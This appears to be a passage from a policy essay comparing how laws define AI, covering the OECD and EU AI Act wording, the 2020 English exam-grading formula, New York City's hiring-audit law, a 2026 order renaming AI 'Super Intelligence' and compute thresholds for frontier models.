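Krafft and colleagues drew on Stephen Cave's research into how people imagine AI. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a sample of the British public to describe AI. Of the 622 people who did, 155 equated it with robots. Cave and colleagues thought this could direct attention to "gun-toting killer robots" and away from algorithmic bias. A larger group, 261 people, described computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, so the robot image was common but not dominant. Because the survey covered the public, it doesn't show what policymakers think.

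Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, made a stronger case in 2023, based more on policymakers' hopes for AI than on their fears. Policymakers commonly describe AI as technology that can do tasks that require human intelligence. According to Chatham House, this definition extends policy to technologies that may not exist for years and makes great advances seem imminent. Governments then weigh expected benefits as heavily as harms they can already document. One national strategy, for instance, weighed the human rights implications of risk-assessment software against its potential to make bail and sentencing more consistent. Chatham House objected that there was ample proof of harm but only uneven evidence of benefit.

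This explains how a humanlike idea of AI could weaken the regulation of existing systems even if no official thinks about extinction. An official who expects next year's software to be far better has a reason to tolerate this year's errors. Part of the argument has dated, because Chatham House relied on examples such as language models that could write a "passable high school essay", and the expected advances have since arrived in many fields. But progress in coding doesn't help the people an old bail algorithm misjudges until someone replaces that algorithm.

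Others reject the choice between present and future harms. Cave himself and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019) that the two groups of researchers should work together because their problems are connected. Methods for making today's systems transparent and accountable may also help to control more powerful ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI could worsen existential risks from other sources.

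Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone presented a related objection at the same 2020 conference as Krafft and colleagues. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, they argued that the usual division between near-term and long-term issues conflates four separate matters: how advanced the technology is, and how soon, how certain and how extreme its effects are. A national network of license plate readers uses old technology and can do harm today, but a future government could also use it to track its opponents for decades. That risk doesn't clearly fit either of the categories Krafft and colleagues contrast, "future technologies" and "existing deployed technologies".

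However, a government may not fund work on both sets of risks, even if they share problems. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its scope to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. This is a fairly clear case of one set of risks displacing another within a public body. But ministers explained the change in terms of national security and crime, and it didn't depend on defining AI by comparison with humans.

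## The functional definition the authors proposed, and its use in law

Krafft and colleagues ended their paper by arguing that a policy definition of AI should fit researchers' understanding of it and cover the technologies that worry the public. From this they derived three criteria. The definition must cover both deployed AI and future applications, be understandable to non-experts, and work in practice for reporting and oversight, so that an official can decide which systems to report.

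None of these criteria requires a definition to exclude anything. "Any computer program" would cover present and future AI and is easy to understand. A city could order its departments to report every program they run, though it wouldn't have time to read all the reports. Much of the later trouble with functional definitions has been about what to exclude.

### The OECD definition of 2019

Krafft and colleagues gave the definition the OECD adopted in May 2019 as an example of a good one. It begins with a "machine-based system", which excludes a clerk applying a scoring rule on paper but hardly any software. The system works towards "human-defined objectives", such as finding stolen cars. It must be able to "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and these must influence "real or virtual environments", such as a street or a web page. A second sentence adds that AI systems have "varying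 levels of autonomy", which excludes little because it sets no minimum.

According to Krafft and colleagues, a licence plate reader fits the definition because it makes recommendations that influence how police interact with their environment. They called the definition "specific enough to include existing technologies", but it includes them because it is broad. They also liked its emphasis on human goals, a merit separate from the three criteria. They said less about whether non-experts would understand the definition, which contains the phrase "virtual environments", a term procurement officers don't often use.

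That May, 42 countries signed up to the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body. These governments had endorsed a functional definition before the paper appeared, so the definitional gap was never complete. The remaining question was whether legislators would use the definition.

### How the wording changed in law

Congress used the OECD's definition almost at once, repeating its first sentence nearly word for word in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act's text, as given in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, adds that such a system uses "machine and human-based inputs" to perceive its environment, turns what it perceives into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options.

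Congress took this description from the OECD too, but made it narrower. The OECD's expert group had written "machine and/or human-based inputs" and had allowed people to build the models by hand. Read literally, the American version requires both kinds of input and an automated analysis. A plate reader probably still qualifies, since the camera supplies one input and the police supply the list of wanted cars, but a scoring formula that a statistician worked out by hand might not.

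The act mainly coordinates federal research, so these details mattered little at first. But presidents then used the definition for other purposes, including Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy. At that time, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies still used the definition in section 238(g), which compares AI to humans, so the federal government was using both types of definition at once.

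The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, replacing "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" because a system can pick up goals from its training data that nobody wrote down. This removed the emphasis on human goals that Krafft and colleagues had praised. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, to cover programs that generate text and images, and required that the system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs. The EU followed this version closely in Article 3(1) of its AI Act, which became law in 2024.

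| | OECD 2019 | US statute | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How it produces outputs | Not stated | Builds models by automated analysis and draws inferences from them | Infers from input | Infers from input |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same | Adds content | Adds content |
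| Autonomy | Varying levels | Not mentioned | Varies | Varying levels |
| Adapts after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies | Optional ("may") |

The word "infers" excludes more software from the EU definition than any other word in it. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's earlier draft, from 2021, instead defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. Critics objected that statistical approaches could cover a great deal of ordinary software.

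In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system. They break the definition into seven elements and give examples of software that falls outside it, including standard spreadsheets, programs that forecast a price from its historical average, and some uses of long-established optimisation methods. Another example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores each position with a hand-written formula. The functional definition is narrower in this case than the Alan Turing Institute's human-comparison definition, which would count the program as AI.

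The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. They also leave unclear whether the definition covers credit scoring by logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have long used. The guidelines mention logistic regression among the techniques that can fall outside the definition, but the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The passage in the guidelines is about optimisation, so a court might well decide that it doesn't exempt a credit score, but a lender could cite it to argue otherwise. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would delay the high-risk rules but leave the definition of an AI system unchanged.

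### Four systems tested against two definitions

The algorithm that graded English school-leavers in 2020 is a useful test because it was simple and did obvious damage. The pandemic had cancelled exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to rank their pupils in each subject. For most classes, a formula then decided how many of each grade a school would receive:

share of pupils given a grade = C + r(q − p)

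C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade, q is the share expected this year from the current pupils' earlier exam results, p is the share expected of the recent pupils from their own earlier results, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record. Suppose 10% of a school's recent pupils got an A, and their earlier results had predicted 12%. If this year's pupils all have earlier results on record, and those results predict 14%, then 12% of them get an A under the formula. In a class of 25, that means only the three pupils the teacher ranked highest get an A, even if the fourth is also good enough for one.

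The formula gave almost 40% of A-level entries in England a lower grade than teachers had proposed. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools, where such classes are more common. The government abandoned the results within days.

The table applies the 2019 OECD text and the EU text to this algorithm and to three products from Krafft and colleagues' survey. The classifications are interpretations of the wording, since no court has ruled on any of them.

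| | 2019 OECD definition | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence plate reader** | Yes. It flags a car for police to stop. | Yes, if it learned to recognise characters from examples. **Doubtful** if programmers wrote all the rules. |
| **Thermal camera** | Probably not. It shows heat as an image and leaves the judgement to the viewer. | No. It converts a signal by a fixed procedure. Added software that detects people could change the answer. |
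| **Roomba** | Yes. It decides where to move in a room. | **Doubtful** for early models that bumped into furniture and turned. Yes for models that learned to recognise obstacles. |
| **2020 exam algorithm** | Yes. It predicted grades, which affected university places. | **Doubtful**, probably not. Statisticians wrote the formula, although it used patterns in past results. |

The OECD column roughly matches how the researchers surveyed in 2019 rated the same products. The EU column depends on how the manufacturer built each product, which a city employee can't tell by looking at the product. For a plate reader, the employee would have to ask the vendor how the software was trained to read plates. This makes the EU definition more precise but harder for non-experts to apply, so it does worse on Krafft and colleagues' second criterion.

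### Too much software, or too little

The 2019 OECD definition covers a thermostat, since it is a machine that decides when to turn on the heating based on a temperature a person sets. It also covers a spreadsheet that projects next year's sales. This breadth does no harm in a law that merely funds research, but if a law requires an audit of every AI system, officials will have to choose which part of it to ignore.

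Adding a requirement such as inference solves that problem but can make the definition too narrow. Matt O'Shaughnessy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2022, pointed out that a definition restricted to advanced techniques can miss simple algorithms that harm people. The EU's AI Act could miss the exam algorithm in this way. The Act lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use in education, and this includes exam grading. But the high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, so a regulator would first have to show that Ofqual's formula "infers". The Commission's 2021 draft, which listed statistical approaches, would probably have covered the formula.

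A pupil who lost a university place would have had the same complaint whether a neural network or a civil servant produced the formula. This is a general weakness of the functional approach. Krafft and colleagues wanted a definition that would keep attention on existing harms, and some of those harms come from software that many AI researchers would find too simple to discuss.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

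New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. It covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

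The law lists a wide range of techniques but applies only if the tool will "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under city officials' narrow interpretation, a score meets this condition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. An applicant can't check this, because only the employer knows how its recruiters weigh the score.

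For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Some of the other employers presumably used no such software, and others may have judged that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers called this situation "null compliance" because one can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

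The city had difficulty too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Local Law 144 bears on Krafft and colleagues' third criterion because it shows that a definition can be clear enough to apply and still fail if the wrong party applies it. The law might have worked better if it had kept the same definition but required every large employer to tell the city which hiring software it uses, including software the employer considers exempt. Seattle's surveillance ordinance, which requires review, comes closer to this.

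### Regulating uses and risks instead

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) that legislators should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope. He found that existing definitions fell short of what lawyers expect of a legal definition, including that it covers neither more nor less than the law's purpose requires. He proposed that legislators instead start from the risk they want to reduce and then name whatever causes it, such as a technical approach like reinforcement learning, a use like facial recognition, or an ability like physically interacting with people.

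Plate readers are easy to regulate this way because a law can name them. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making takes a similar but broader approach. It applies to technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers in government, which would cover a formula as simple as Ofqual's.

The drawback of listing uses is that legislators have to anticipate them. A list written in 2019 would have included face matching but probably not chatbots that give medical advice, whereas the OECD definition covered those chatbots before they existed. Krafft and colleagues' first criterion is that a definition should cover future applications as well as current ones, which favours a general definition.

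Disputes about scope also remain. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, without mentioning AI. In 2020, Ofqual said its grading involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. The dispute was then about whether a teacher's ranking counted as human involvement, rather than whether the formula was AI.

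The EU's AI Act combines both approaches, with a general definition of AI followed by a list of high-risk uses. Thermostats therefore need little paperwork even if they count as AI. But the high-risk duties apply only if a system both meets the definition and has a listed use, so a formula like Ofqual's might not be covered. For existing harms, it would be safer to apply the duties to any software put to a listed use, whether or not it counts as AI.

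### Executive Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

In the United States, the term federal agencies use for AI now differs from the one defined in existing statutes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Executive Order 14434 applies to agencies' future letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

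The order defines Super Intelligence as anything that meets the definition of AI in section 9401(3). A plate reader that fits that section's OECD-derived wording therefore counts as Super Intelligence in a new federal report. The Sanders-Casar bill uses nearly the same term for something far more capable.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House objected to the name "artificial intelligence" partly because it suggests that the tools merely copy human thinking. Krafft and colleagues might have sympathised with this. But most people in the industry use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, so the new name also invites a comparison with humans, and a more extreme one. If names influence which systems officials think of, the order makes the Seattle problem worse, because an employee who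 didn't think of a plate reader as AI is unlikely to think of it as Super Intelligence. The order doesn't change which systems the law covers.

The definition could still change. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. On 6 December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the section 9401(3) wording as the order's definition. No replacement appears to be public, although Kratsios could have submitted a draft privately. Only Congress can amend the statute. A new statutory definition could affect federal research funding and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's work on AI standards.

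Agencies use both terms. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. That meaning would be narrower than the order's and closer to the industry's.

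### Defining frontier models by computing power or ability

Laws about catastrophic risk need to single out the most capable models, which the term "machine-based system" doesn't do. Most of these laws have instead used the amount of computation that went into training, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶.

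The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That estimate is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

A computing threshold does well on Krafft and colleagues' third criterion, because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts and a regulator can check the records. It is a less reliable measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and they can train a small model on a large model's outputs, a method called distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 therefore also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it, and the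 developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose that risk.

Defining frontier models by what they can do avoids the proxy but requires someone to test them. The Sanders-Casar bill takes this approach with its precursor traits, as does the Trump administration in a voluntary scheme for AI developers. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers in the scheme can ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify, which they may need to do because they can't see the benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents anyone outside government from checking whether the NSA set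 the threshold sensibly or applied it consistently.

License plate readers and hiring software fall far below all of these thresholds. A legislature that passed only a frontier law would leave them unregulated, even though a definition based on computing power doesn't compare AI with humans.
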